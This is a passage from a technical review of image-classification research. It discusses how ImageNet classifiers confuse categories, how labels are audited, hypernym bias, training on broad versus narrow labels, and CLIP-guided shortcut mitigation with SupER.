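Both methods also address only the shortcuts that someone has listed. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. The worked example shows how this can happen when it includes a second shortcut of the same size and reliability, independent of the first. After one step of size 0.1, the two shortcuts together already give most images a high score for the correct label, so little loss is left and the next step adds only 0.042 to the second shortcut's weight. If reweighting has removed the first shortcut, more loss remains and the same step adds 0.081, almost twice as much.

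Kihara and colleagues report a similar trade-off for adversarial training, which requires no list of shortcuts. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the loss of accuracy from high-frequency noise by 28.1 percentage points but lowered accuracy on pictures with altered hues by 11.2 points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 7.9 points, so the experiment does not show that the network came to rely on colour instead of fine texture. A test with noise alone would have missed both drops in accuracy.

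## Which categories do classifiers confuse?

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, classifiers mostly confuse closely related categories, such as two breeds of dog. When a ResNet-50 gets an image wrong, its answer still falls in the correct one of three broad groups (animals, manufactured objects and everything else) about nine times out of ten. But related categories usually look alike, so this pattern does not show that the network has learned how they are related. Many of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

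### Close in appearance or close in the tree

Two categories are close in appearance if their photographs share colours, textures, shapes or settings. They are close in the category tree if they have a common ancestor only a few levels up. A pair of categories can be close in both senses, in only one, or in neither.

| | Close in the tree | Far apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in appearance | Two dog breeds | A leopard and a leopard-print sofa |
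| Different in appearance | A whale and a bat (both mammals) | A truck and a mushroom |

A classifier that relied only on appearance would confuse dog breeds, and so would one whose errors followed the category hierarchy. Confusion between breeds is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the category "dog". The first classifier might confuse a leopard with a leopard-print sofa, and the second might confuse a whale with a bat, since both are mammals. Neither should confuse a truck with a mushroom. Images can also look similar in different ways. The sofa has the leopard's texture but not its outline, so a network that used global shape would have little trouble telling them apart.

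The WordNet tree is only a rough guide to what people consider similar. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had five reviewers examine the mistakes of a large vision transformer. The reviewers judged 80.9 per cent of the mistakes to be confusions between similar things when the predicted and true classes had the same parent in WordNet, and 54.3 per cent when the nearest common ancestor was three levels up. "Goblet" and "vase" are four levels from a common ancestor, but the reviewers still considered the difference between them a fine distinction.

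### Errors within and across superclasses

Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, grouped 253 ImageNet classes into ten superclasses: bird, boat, car, cat, dog, fruit, fungus, insect, monkey and truck. A ResNet-18 trained to name the superclass was right 96.52 per cent of the time, compared with 71.18 per cent for another trained to name the subclass. Wen and colleagues concluded that most errors happen within a superclass.

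The conclusion is plausible, but the two figures come from networks trained for different tasks. The network trained to name subclasses might confuse superclasses more often than the one trained to tell them apart. Dogs also make up 46 per cent of the test images, and the ten-way network recognised them especially well. Its average accuracy would be 92.4 per cent if every superclass counted equally.

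Errors across superclasses are also uneven. The network classified 17.7 per cent of trucks as cars, which is unsurprising because a pickup looks like a car and is close to it in the tree. It also classified 5.1 per cent of fruit as insects, although the two are far apart in the tree. Insects often sit on plants, so a shared background or a second object in the picture may be responsible, but the confusion matrix does not show which.

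To count errors within superclasses directly, one has to use the same network's answers at both levels. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, did this with networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They translated each predicted class into one of three superclasses: manufactured objects (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80). If *a* is a network's accuracy over the classes and *A* its accuracy over the superclasses, the share of its errors that stay within a superclass is

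(*A* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For ResNet-50 this is (0.977 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.89. For comparison, Malashin and colleagues also sorted the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. Applying this formula to their accuracies gives the last two columns of the table. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy, 1,000 classes | Accuracy, 3 superclasses | Errors within a superclass | Errors within a random group |
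|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 97.7 | 89 | 41 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 96.3 | 88 | 44 |
| Vision transformer | 75.6 | 97.1 | 88 | 44 |
| MobileNet-V3 (a small CNN) | 75.6 | 97.2 | 89 | 44 |

The shares are twice as high for real superclasses as for random groups, so having only three groups does not fully explain the pattern. But the superclasses are so broad that mistaking a dog for a beetle counts as an error within a superclass.

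Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, used much narrower groups. They went through all 1,000 classes and formed 161 superclasses of things that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, with an average of 6.7 classes each. They tested 962 models and did not count an answer as wrong if it named another object in the picture. Confusions within these narrow groups accounted for up to 88 per cent of a model's errors on organisms, but at most 50 per cent on manufactured objects. The rule that classifiers confuse close relatives therefore holds much better for animals than for household goods. (The section "Does a category hierarchy make mistakes milder?" covers methods that change where the errors fall.)

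### Broad categories come first

A hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is for "whippet". Malashin and colleagues use "hypernym bias" to mean the tendency of networks to learn to distinguish broad categories before narrow ones. They tested for it by converting the networks' predictions into superclasses after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The networks never received superclass labels, so any early success with superclasses had to come from training on the 1,000 classes.

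A network that picked one of the 1,000 classes at random would get the superclass right about 44 per cent of the time. It would therefore start much closer to its final accuracy on superclasses than on classes, so comparing the two levels directly would be misleading. The random groups correct for this because they are the same size as the real superclasses and equally easy to guess. ResNet-50 reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy after 6 epochs for the real superclasses and after 64 for the random groups. Smaller superclasses took longer. The researchers found the same order in a smaller image collection with 20 superclasses and in a text classifier.

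They suggest that classes in the same superclass share features. A feature common to many animals appears in far more training images than one specific to whippets, so the network has more examples to learn it from. They found no support for two other explanations. The early layers were not enough to recognise the superclasses, and early in training, recognising the superclasses depended on fine image detail at least as much as recognising the individual classes did.

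Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes in the network's features with their distances in WordNet. In the upper layers, the correlation between the two rose quickly in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 midway through training and then declined. The decline makes sense because the loss treats all wrong answers alike. Once a network separates animals from furniture, it can lower the loss further only by separating classes within those groups, and in the extreme case all classes end up equally far apart.

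Animals differ from manufactured objects in their fur and outline, but also in their usual surroundings, so these results don't show which features separate the superclasses. Xiao and colleagues' networks could often predict a broad class from the background alone. Some of the early progress with superclasses could therefore come from learning to recognise backgrounds such as grass and living rooms.

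### Do unusual textures cause errors in natural photographs?

The texture experiments in earlier sections used altered pictures. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for the effect in ordinary photographs, which requires a way to tell what texture each one contains. They started with 362,880 computer-generated images of 56 textures, such as "striped", "hairy" and "honeycombed", and had a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classify them. For texture *i* and object class *j*, they calculated an association value

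*A*ᵢⱼ = *P*(*j*|*i*) × *P*(*i*|*j*) × (1 − *H*ᵢ) × (1 − *H*ⱼ).

*P*(*j*|*i*) is the share of images of texture *i* that the network classified as *j*, and *P*(*i*|*j*) is the share of images classified as *j* that showed texture *i*. The entropies *H*ᵢ and *H*ⱼ measure how widely the answers are spread, so the value is highest when a texture and a class occur almost exclusively with each other. Many of the strongest associations are intuitive. For example, the network tended to classify grids as window screens and waffled textures as waffle irons.

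Each texture now has a row of 1,000 association values, one for every class. To identify the texture in a photograph, Hoak and colleagues take the network's 1,000 class probabilities for the photograph and choose the texture whose row is closest to them in direction. They call the most frequent texture in each class its dominant texture. Accuracy on photographs with the dominant texture was up to 67 percentage points higher than on the others, depending on the network. They conclude that confident and accurate classification requires a texture associated with the class.

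The method can't support that conclusion, because it infers the texture from the classifier's own answer. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a zebra and, for whatever reason, assigns "honeycomb" a probability of 90 per cent. This output resembles its usual response to honeycomb patterns, so the method records a honeycombed texture even if the stripes are clearly visible. The photograph then counts both as an error and as a zebra without the dominant texture. A network that made all its mistakes for reasons unrelated to texture would therefore still show a gap in accuracy.

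Hoak and colleagues checked the method against human judgement. Ten graduate students chose the best of four texture names for each of 200 photographs and agreed with the method 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Agreement was above 90 per cent for "hairy" but only 13 per cent for "cobwebbed". The method therefore picks up some information about texture. But the students' answers would have been more useful as the texture labels than as a check on the method, since they do not depend on the network's predictions.

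The same problem affects their result on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that its creators chose because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. More than 90 per cent of the photographs had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. One would expect the method to give such a high figure when nearly all the network's answers are wrong, so the figure does not show that texture explains the errors.

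Altering the texture itself, as Burgert and colleagues did in their smoothing test, gives better evidence of cause. Their test showed that texture affects classifiers' answers, but nobody has shown that unusual textures account for most errors on natural photographs.

### How many of the errors are real?

An ImageNet photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Vasudevan and colleagues tested a vision transformer with three billion parameters on 20,000 validation images for which earlier reviewers had listed all acceptable answers. The model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel reviewed them and found that in 298, or 44 per cent, the answer was correct or debatable, or the label was faulty. In the example behind the paper's title, the label was "dough" and the model answered "bagel".

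The most complete check so far is ReImageNet, a relabelling of all 50,000 validation images described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that stood out at first sight, with suggestions from several models. They found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that about 12 per cent of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8 per cent of images that contain no ImageNet class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier check of 625 classes, had put the share of such images at about 5 per cent. Some mistakes are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others take an expert to spot, such as a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost identical.

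With corrected labels, the accuracy of EVA-02, a very strong network trained on ImageNet labels, rose only from 91.33 to 91.38 per cent, although the best classifiers might be expected to gain most. Volkov and colleagues' figures for different kinds of image may explain why the gain was so small. The table leaves out images without any ImageNet class, and its error counts are calculated from the accuracies.

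| Kind of image | Images | Accuracy by the new labels (%) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, original label correct | 28,685 | 96.9 | about 890 |
| Several classes, original label among them | 15,279 | 96.7 | about 510 |
| Original label wrong | 4,150 | 33.6 | about 2,750 |

Two thirds of the errors occur on images whose original label was wrong. The two overall accuracies imply that EVA-02 gave the wrong original label for at least 1,370 of these, or a third, probably because it learned from training photographs with the same mistakes. Correcting the labels therefore removes some of its errors but adds about as many new ones. GPT-5.4, a general model that depends less on ImageNet's labels, gained 5.1 percentage points from the correction.

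EVA-02 fails on about 3 per cent of images in the top row, where neither a wrong label nor a second class can explain the error. This is probably the best available estimate of its real error rate on simple pictures, but it depends on the annotators, who were not wildlife experts. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with an earlier relabelling and found that for 14 per cent of images the two disagree about whether the original label is right.

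Guo also shows that wrong labels are more common among images that classifiers get wrong. By his count, 11.1 per cent of all validation images have a wrong label, compared with 28 per cent of those that one ResNet-50 misclassifies and 61 per cent of those that all 66 of his ImageNet-trained classifiers misclassify. In only 11 per cent of this last group is there one labelled object, a correct label and no model prediction that matches anything in the image. A set of "hard" images can therefore consist largely of mislabelled ones. ImageNet-A seems to be an exception, perhaps because people selected clear pictures for it. One annotator found wrong labels in 10 per cent of the 140 images they could decide, about the same share as in ImageNet.

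ImageNet's list of classes causes some of the confusion between animals. Ecologists reviewed its 269 classes of wild animals for *Bugs in the Data* (2022) and found that 11.5 per cent are not clearly defined and 11.9 per cent overlap with others. Training cannot stop a network from confusing classes that overlap.

### What the real errors look like

Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 mistakes that survived their review into four kinds.

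| Kind of mistake | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | 64.0 | A wall clock called a sundial |
| Object not on the list of classes, called something similar | 14.3 | A chinchilla called a hamster |
| Misleading association | 13.8 | A desk with a mouse and monitor called a desktop computer, with no computer in view |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9 | A stove called a hamper |

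(The section "Why do surface features hide objects of unknown classes?" returns to cases like the chinchilla.) The panel judged 40.7 per cent of the mistakes to be major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the classes. In one, the network called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. On a smaller set of 1,000 images, the network scored 97.8 per cent and the best human labeller scored 97.4. The labeller did better than the network on objects (99.0 against 98.1) but worse on organisms (95.4 against 97.4), where labelling requires knowing the species.

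These kinds describe how the two classes are related, not which visual feature misled the network. A shared coat pattern could cause many of the confusions between similar animals. The audit therefore doesn't show how often a network confuses two unrelated things because their surfaces look alike, as with the leopard and the sofa.

Peychev and colleagues automated this sorting to apply it to all 962 models. Their program attributes an error to a misleading association if the predicted class often appears in photographs with a class that is present in the image, as skis do with ski masks. By this count, such associations explain up to 15 per cent of errors on manufactured objects. But on the 378 mistakes that the human panel also sorted, the panel found 52 misleading associations and the program found 31, with only 7 in common. The 15 per cent figure is therefore very uncertain. The program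 was much more reliable for confusions of similar classes, where it agreed with the panel in 192 of 242 cases.

They also found that more accurate models make a smaller share of errors that the program can't explain, which they treat as the most severe. Vasudevan and colleagues found no significant difference in severity between their transformer and a slightly more accurate model, but comparing two models of similar accuracy is a weak test. Malashin and colleagues' results fit the wider trend, as ResNet-18 made 44 per cent more errors than ResNet-50 overall but 61 per cent more errors between their three superclasses.

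## What changes when a network learns broad categories as well as narrow ones?

Training on broad categories and then on narrow ones made a small network more tolerant of noise and blur, but the category hierarchy itself was probably not the reason. Broad labels on their own often made the network worse. Methods that use a broad category as something other than a label have produced larger gains, for instance by using the category "bird" to show the network which part of the picture contains the bird.

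### Thirty narrow categories in ten broad ones

Ahn and colleagues took 30 basic-level categories from ImageNet, three from each of ten superordinate categories: mammal, bird, insect, fruit, vegetable, vehicle, container, kitchen appliance, musical instrument and tool. The mammals, for example, were lions, gazelles and orangutans. Their CNN had ten convolutional layers and about a million parameters, compared with about 23 million in ResNet-50.

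They kept the photographs and the design the same and changed only the labels. One scheme used only basic labels, and another used only superordinate labels. The other two used both levels in sequence, one starting with basic labels and the other with superordinate labels.

A network trained on ten broad labels has no output for "banana", so the researchers needed a test that did not depend on the final layer. They averaged the feature vectors of all training images in a category to get a prototype. They then assigned each of 467 test photographs from a separate collection, THINGS, to the category whose prototype was closest in direction to the photograph's feature vector. The first two columns of figures give percentage accuracy on undistorted pictures, and the last gives a correlation with human brain responses.

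| Training labels | 10 superordinate categories | 30 basic categories | Match with brain responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 85 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Superordinate only | 89 | 66 | 0.42 |
| Basic, then superordinate | 91 | 78 | 0.50 |
| Superordinate, then basic | 90 | 81 | 0.54 |

The researchers then distorted the pictures at six increasing strengths by moving, rotating, resizing or shearing them, changing their brightness, adding black and white specks, or blurring them. With specks or blur, training on superordinate and then basic labels gave significantly better results than the other three schemes at both category levels. With changes of position or brightness, it was often no better than training on basic labels alone. The advantage was larger for natural categories than for manufactured ones. Even the network trained on superordinate and then basic labels lost about 50 per cent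 of its accuracy under distortions that hardly affect people.

The network trained only on superordinate labels was brittle. At first it named superordinate categories more accurately than the network trained only on basic labels, but it lost that lead after about two of the six steps of added noise, according to the researchers' fitted curves. It was also much worse at naming basic categories, which it had not been trained to do. Still, its features contained a good deal of information about them. A linear classifier trained on those features told the 30 basic categories apart with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 87 per cent for the network trained on basic labels.

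For the texture test, Ahn and colleagues used style transfer to make hybrid images and calculated shape bias. When the networks classified images by basic category, superordinate-then-basic training gave a shape bias of 0.59 and the reverse order gave 0.55. Both single-level schemes gave less than 0.5. But when the same networks classified images by superordinate category, none classified more images by shape than by texture. One possible reason is that a prototype for "mammal" averages the outlines of three quite different animals, while the fur they share remains after averaging. As in other conflict tests, the higher scores could also reflect a weaker response to texture.

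Another test measured how well the network's features separate the categories, by comparing the distance between categories with the spread within each one. The four schemes did not differ significantly at either level, so any benefit of broad labels did not come from noticeably better separation.

### Comparing the networks with people

For the brain comparison in the table, Ahn and colleagues used existing scans of three people looking at two photographs from each of the same 30 categories. They calculated how similar the brain's response to each category was to its response to every other, did the same with the network's prototypes, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Superordinate-then-basic training had the highest correlation, but only its lead over superordinate labels alone was statistically significant. Its lead over basic labels alone, 0.54 against 0.50, could be due to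 chance.

The researchers also asked 51 people to pick the odd one out of three pictures, and collected 9,697 judgements. Each network chose the picture whose prototype was least similar to the other two. With a lemon, an orange and a minivan, the networks trained on superordinate labels all agreed with people about 90 per cent of the time, and the basic-only network agreed 87 per cent of the time. The best possible score was 92 per cent, because people do not always agree with one another. With three things from different superordinate categories, such as an orangutan, a minivan and a lemon, training on superordinate labels alone gave the highest agreement of the four schemes, 63 per cent against 59 for basic labels alone. With three fruits, both two-level networks reached 62 per cent and the basic-only network 56, but this difference was not significant.

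Training a network on broad labels as well as narrow ones brings its similarity judgments only a few points closer to people's, mostly in cases where the broad category is enough to determine the answer.

### Is the hierarchy responsible?

An additional experiment by Ahn and colleagues makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the hierarchy itself. They grouped the 30 basic categories at random into ten meaningless superordinate ones, so that flutes, lemons and lions might share a label. A network trained on these labels and then on the basic ones did very well, sometimes comparably to the network that had learned "mammal" and "fruit" first. They conclude that starting with coarse labels is generally helpful, which is a weaker claim than that the network benefits from learning how categories are related.

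It could be weaker still, because a network trained in two stages gets a second round of training, and the main paper does not say whether the single-stage networks trained for equally long. Ahn and colleagues stopped each run when the loss on validation images was lowest, which prevents obvious undertraining but does not equalise the amount of training. The comparison between the two orders is safer because both have two stages.

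The researchers also don't state in the main paper how many networks they trained per scheme. Their statistics treat the test images as the random sample, so a significant result means that the difference would probably appear again with new images, but not necessarily with new networks. Networks trained under the same scheme from different random starting weights can differ, and a gap of 0.04 in shape bias is small enough for this variation to matter.

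Scale probably matters more than the labels. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels generally handled the distortions better than all four small networks, except for the black and white specks. When Ahn and colleagues trained a network without labels and matched it to their own in size and data, it did far worse than those trained with labels. They leave open whether superordinate labels would still help a large modern network.

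### What the members of a category share

Training a network to predict a label encourages it to use features that the category's members share and other categories lack. These features differ between broad and narrow categories, so adding broad labels can make the network rely more on shape or more on background.

Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of sparrows, gulls, lions and gazelles. Suppose also that every sparrow has streaked brown plumage and no other animal does, that every bird has a beak, and that sky appears in 80 per cent of the bird photographs and 10 per cent of the others. The table gives the best accuracy a network could reach with each feature alone.

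| Feature | Four narrow labels | "Bird" or "mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| Streaked plumage | 50% | 75% |
| Sky | 42.5% | 85% |
| Beak | 50% | 100% |

A network trained only on narrow labels can recognize sparrows by their plumage alone, which is as useful as the beak. When the network must also learn the label "bird", sparrow plumage doesn't help it recognize gulls, so the beak becomes clearly more useful. This is the argument for using broad labels to reduce reliance on texture. It is strongest when the members of a category have very different surfaces, as lemons and bananas do. When members share a surface, as most mammals share fur, texture also helps the network predict the broad label.

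Switching from narrow to broad labels increases the sky's usefulness as a cue even more. The sky cannot distinguish a sparrow from a gull, so a network trained on narrow labels must learn something about the birds even if it also uses the sky. With broad labels, the sky predicts the correct label 85 per cent of the time. The beak is more predictive, but the sky is more available (easier for the network to extract). Narrower labels made Xiao and colleagues' networks slightly less sensitive to a misleading background, which fits this account.

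Learning both levels might combine the benefits, since the broad labels make the beak useful to learn and the narrow ones limit how much the sky helps. That would fit the poor results of superordinate labels alone, but Ahn and colleagues did not change backgrounds in their experiments. They instead attribute the improvement to the order in which the network learns the labels. The features that lions and gazelles share are harder to find than those specific to lions, so a network that starts with "mammal" has to search more widely, while one that starts with "lion" may learn only a few obvious features. The success of the meaningless categories is compatible with this, because flutes, lemons and lions have no obvious feature in common.

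Malashin and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers already learn some broad distinctions from narrow labels, so explicit broad labels may also add less than expected.

### Dogs instead of dog breeds

Most ImageNet labels are subordinate, so the nearest broader level is the basic one. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, compared the 1,000 original labels with 308 basic-level labels for the same pictures. They used Inception-v3, a large CNN. Two further networks learned one level first and then had their last block of layers tuned with the other level added. In this second stage the loss was

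0.5 × loss on the basic label + 0.5 × loss on the subordinate label,

so that the network would not forget what it had learned before.

When the learned features were grouped by similarity, dog breeds formed several separate clusters in the network trained on breeds, but a single tight cluster in the one trained on basic labels. The second network's categories also split into natural things, artificial things and dogs, although the labels didn't include "natural" or "artificial". Dogs probably formed a separate group because ImageNet has so many of them.

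The researchers compared the features with human judgement by using people's ratings of how alike the two pictures were in each of the 7,140 pairs that 120 pictures can form. *R*² is the share of the variation in these ratings that the network's similarities account for.

| Training | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Subordinate labels only | 0.38 |
| Basic labels only | 0.57 |
| Basic first, then subordinate added | 0.41 |
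| Subordinate first, then basic added | 0.57 |

The difference is large, but the comparison is flawed because Peterson and colleagues trained the basic-label network themselves from scratch and used a subordinate-label network that others had trained. They also mention that an earlier, comparable network trained only on subordinate labels had matched people about as well as their basic-label network. The low 0.38 may therefore partly reflect something peculiar to the subordinate-label network they used.

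Ahn and colleagues did best with the opposite order, broader labels first, but the two studies used different levels. In both, the final training stage of the most human-like network introduced basic-level labels, whether the network had started with broader or narrower ones. This could mean that people's judgements are organised around the basic level, but it could also be a coincidence, since there are only two studies and the differences in one of them were small.

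Peterson and colleagues also looked at how the networks extend a new word. If people see one Dalmatian called a "dax", they tend to accept other dogs as daxes too, but after three Dalmatians they become stricter. For a test picture *q*, the researchers set the network's willingness to extend the word to

*g*(*q*) = exp(−*n* · *d*(*q*, *c*)) / Σⱼ exp(−*n* · *d*(*q*ⱼ, *c*)),

where *c* is the average feature vector of the examples, *d* is the distance, *n* is the number of examples, and the sum runs over all the test pictures. The network trained on breeds hardly extended the word to other dogs. The three that had learned basic labels did so much more. The increasing strictness is less of a finding, because multiplying the distance by *n* builds it into the formula.

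Training on basic labels first can also improve accuracy on narrow categories. Peterson and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and Cottrell, who trained a network on the 308 basic labels and then on the original 1,000. This network was more accurate on the 1,000 than one trained only on them.

### Does "dog" cover a new breed?

If a network has learned what dogs have in common, it should recognise a breed it has never seen as a dog. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests this by training a network to name superclasses while showing it only some of the subclasses of each. The test pictures come from the remaining subclasses, so "dog" might mean poodles and terriers in training and Dalmatians in the test. All the pictures come from ImageNet, so the training and test sets don't differ in how they were collected.

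WordNet was not suitable in its original form because it groups categories by meaning rather than appearance. It places umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", although they look nothing alike. Some categories have two parents, and the branch under "dog" is 25 times as large as the one under "cat", so categories at the same depth can differ greatly in generality. Santurkar and colleagues reorganised the tree by hand according to appearance and put categories of similar generality at the same depth. They then chose the superclasses for four tasks and randomly divided the subclasses within each superclass.

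| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | Mammal, appliance |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | Fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | Ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | Fence, ball |

Networks that did well on new pictures of familiar subclasses usually lost more than 30 per cent in accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses. More accurate networks tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy. Methods designed to make networks robust to noise and similar distortions helped a little, but sometimes lowered accuracy on familiar subclasses.

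Santurkar and colleagues also retrained the final layer on pictures of the new subclasses. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so some of the problem lies in the features. A network that learns "dog" from poodles and terriers does not need features that also describe a Dalmatian, and evidently does not reliably learn them.

People's accuracy fell very little on unfamiliar subclasses. Participants saw two unnamed groups of pictures and sorted new pictures into one group or the other. In Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar subclasses was within the margin of error. But this task was easier than the networks' task, with two options instead of 13 to 30. Participants could also use what they already knew, even without the names. Anyone who sees a group of poodles and terriers will guess that it is a group of dogs, and has probably seen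 Dalmatians before. The result is stronger evidence that the superclasses make sense to people than that people generalise better than networks from the same experience.

### Using the word "bird" to find the bird

In the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, the water in the background predicts the labels as well as the birds do. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present SupER, a method that uses the superclass to specify that the labels refer to birds.

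The superclass has a different role here than it did for Ahn and colleagues. Every picture has the same superclass, "bird", so it can only help the network find the relevant part of the picture, not tell a waterbird from a landbird.

SupER gets this information from CLIP. It gives CLIP a picture and the words "a bird" and calculates how much each part of CLIP's last convolutional layer contributes to the match. It weights each filter's responses by the average effect that a small change in them would have on the match, adds up the weighted responses, drops the negative values and rescales the rest from 0 to 1. This produces a coarse map *M* with high values on the bird. The map 1 − *M* marks everything else, so nobody has to specify the shortcut.

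The network being trained is a ResNet-50 that encodes the picture as two lists of 256 numbers each, one meant for the bird and one for the rest. A separate classifier predicts the label from each list. For both classifiers, SupER draws a map of the image regions behind the prediction, *m*ᵣ for the relevant list and *m*ᵢ for the irrelevant one. It then penalises the differences from CLIP's maps:

*A* = ‖*M* − *m*ᵣ‖² + ‖(1 − *M*) − *m*ᵢ‖².

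Suppose a picture has four regions, with a bird in the first, and CLIP gives them the values 1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1. If the relevant classifier relies mostly on the third region, with values of 0.3, 0, 1 and 0.2, the first half of the penalty is 0.49 + 0.04 + 1 + 0.01 = 1.54. If training changes the classifier's values to 1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, that half drops to 0.06.

The full loss for a picture is

*L* = *C*ᵣ + *C*ᵢ + *λ*₁*V* + *λ*₂*A* + *λ*₃‖*w*ᵣ‖².

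*C*ᵣ and *C*ᵢ are the cross-entropy losses of the two classifiers. *V* is the loss of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the picture from its code. This loss is the error of the rebuilt picture plus a constant *β* times a penalty that pushes the entries of the code to vary independently, which makes a single entry less likely to mix the bird with the water. The constants *λ*₁ to *λ*₃ set the weight of each part.

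The last term penalises large weights *w*ᵣ in the relevant classifier. If beak and feet always agree in training, weights of 1 and 0 give the same score as 0.5 and 0.5. The squared weights add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller when the classifier uses both features. Liu and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that, with enough data, using both is safer when nobody knows which relevant feature will stay reliable. They also prove that it is best to leave out a feature known to be irrelevant. SupER therefore discards the irrelevant classifier after training and uses only the relevant one to classify images.

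### What SupER achieves

The table compares SupER with other methods by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The column headings give the share of training pictures in which the bird and background match.

| Method | Background labels in training | 95% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| CLIP, trained further on Waterbirds | No | 70.2 | 48.8 |
| CnC, which trains twice | No | 86.5 | 62.1 |
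| Training on the highest group loss | Yes | 87.2 | 56.5 |
| Retraining the last layer | Yes | 89.7 | 48.2 |
| SupER | No | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary training with backgrounds removed | – | 85.6 | 83.0 |

With 95 per cent matching, SupER does slightly worse than several other methods. Its average accuracy is also lower than that of ordinary training, at 87.3 per cent against 90.7. SupER has the advantage when the training pictures contain no exceptions. Two of the four groups are then empty, so methods that rebalance the groups cannot do so. SupER's result in this case is close to the one in the bottom row, where the network never sees a background.

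In one test, the training pictures showed cats with sofas and beds and dogs with boats and surfboards, while the test pictures showed both animals with shelves. SupER had a worst-group accuracy of 71.4 per cent, compared with 59.5 for the best competitor that also used no group labels. SpuCo Dogs contains large and small dogs, and its training set includes both sizes in both indoor and outdoor scenes. There, simple reweighting with known groups reached 84.7 per cent and SupER reached 69.7. The older methods may be the better choice when background labels exist and every group has training examples.

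CLIP makes a good guide even though it does badly on Waterbirds, because finding a bird is easier than deciding what kind it is. CLIP may use water to recognise a waterbird and still produce a decent map for "a bird".

The method depends heavily on the right word, as Liu and colleagues found by changing it.

| Word given to CLIP instead of "bird" | Change at 95% match (points) | Change at 100% match (points) |
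|---|---|---|
| Waterfowl | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Songbird | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| Animal | −29.2 | −44.8 |

Using "waterfowl" as the broad category barely harms SupER's results, even though most of the birds in the collection are not waterfowl, probably because CLIP's map for the word still covers the bird. "Animal" is correct for every picture, but using it loses 44.8 points, which from 79.7 would leave SupER at about 35 per cent, below ordinary training. Replacing "dog" with "animal" in the dog collections did less harm, losing 14.1 points on SpuCo Dogs and an average of 4.8 on another collection. Liu and colleagues suggest that the broader word fits the visible features less closely. A broad category therefore helps here only if CLIP can turn its name into an accurate outline, and basic-level words such as "bird" and "dog" seem to work best.

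Other parts of the method matter less. Removing the penalty on large weights, the part with the most theory behind it, lowered scores by only 0.1 to 3.5 points. Giving no weight to the irrelevant classifier lowered scores by 3.5 to 7.3 points on three collections and raised them by 1.1 on a fourth. Moderate values of *β* and of the weight of CLIP's guidance worked better than very low or very high ones.

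SupER needs no group labels for its training pictures, but Liu and colleagues used background labels for the validation pictures to stop training when worst-group accuracy peaked. In the version with perfect matching, the validation set also contained the two combinations missing from training. They say they did this only for a fair comparison with earlier work, but someone without such labels might get lower accuracy. They also tuned the settings for each collection, and the weight of CLIP's guidance ranged from 1 to 80.

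A map of the object also can't help if the shortcut is on the object. On a set of face pictures where age predicted gender in 99.5 per cent of the training examples, SupER classified 62.8 per cent of the exceptions correctly, compared with 57.0 per cent for ordinary training and 63.1 per cent for the best competing method. Fur and scales are also on the animal, so the map is unlikely to make a network less dependent on texture.

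### Learning similarity from people

A network can also learn broad categories without being given their names. An ordinary vision transformer trained to classify images represents lizards as more similar to some plants and fruits than to other animals, because their pictures share textures, colours or backgrounds. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues corrected this using human judgements of similarity.

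Human judgements are expensive, so they first trained a "teacher" to imitate them. They took the features *x* of a large network trained on images and text and adjusted them with a linear transformation,

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*,

choosing *W* and *b* so that the similarities between images predicted which of three pictures people would call the odd one out. A penalty kept *W* close to a simple rescaling, to preserve the finer distinctions the network already made. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of the triplets, where disagreement between people limits the best possible score to about 67.

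The researchers then let the teacher sort ImageNet pictures into clusters, without using the labels, and drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *i* and *j* belong together, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

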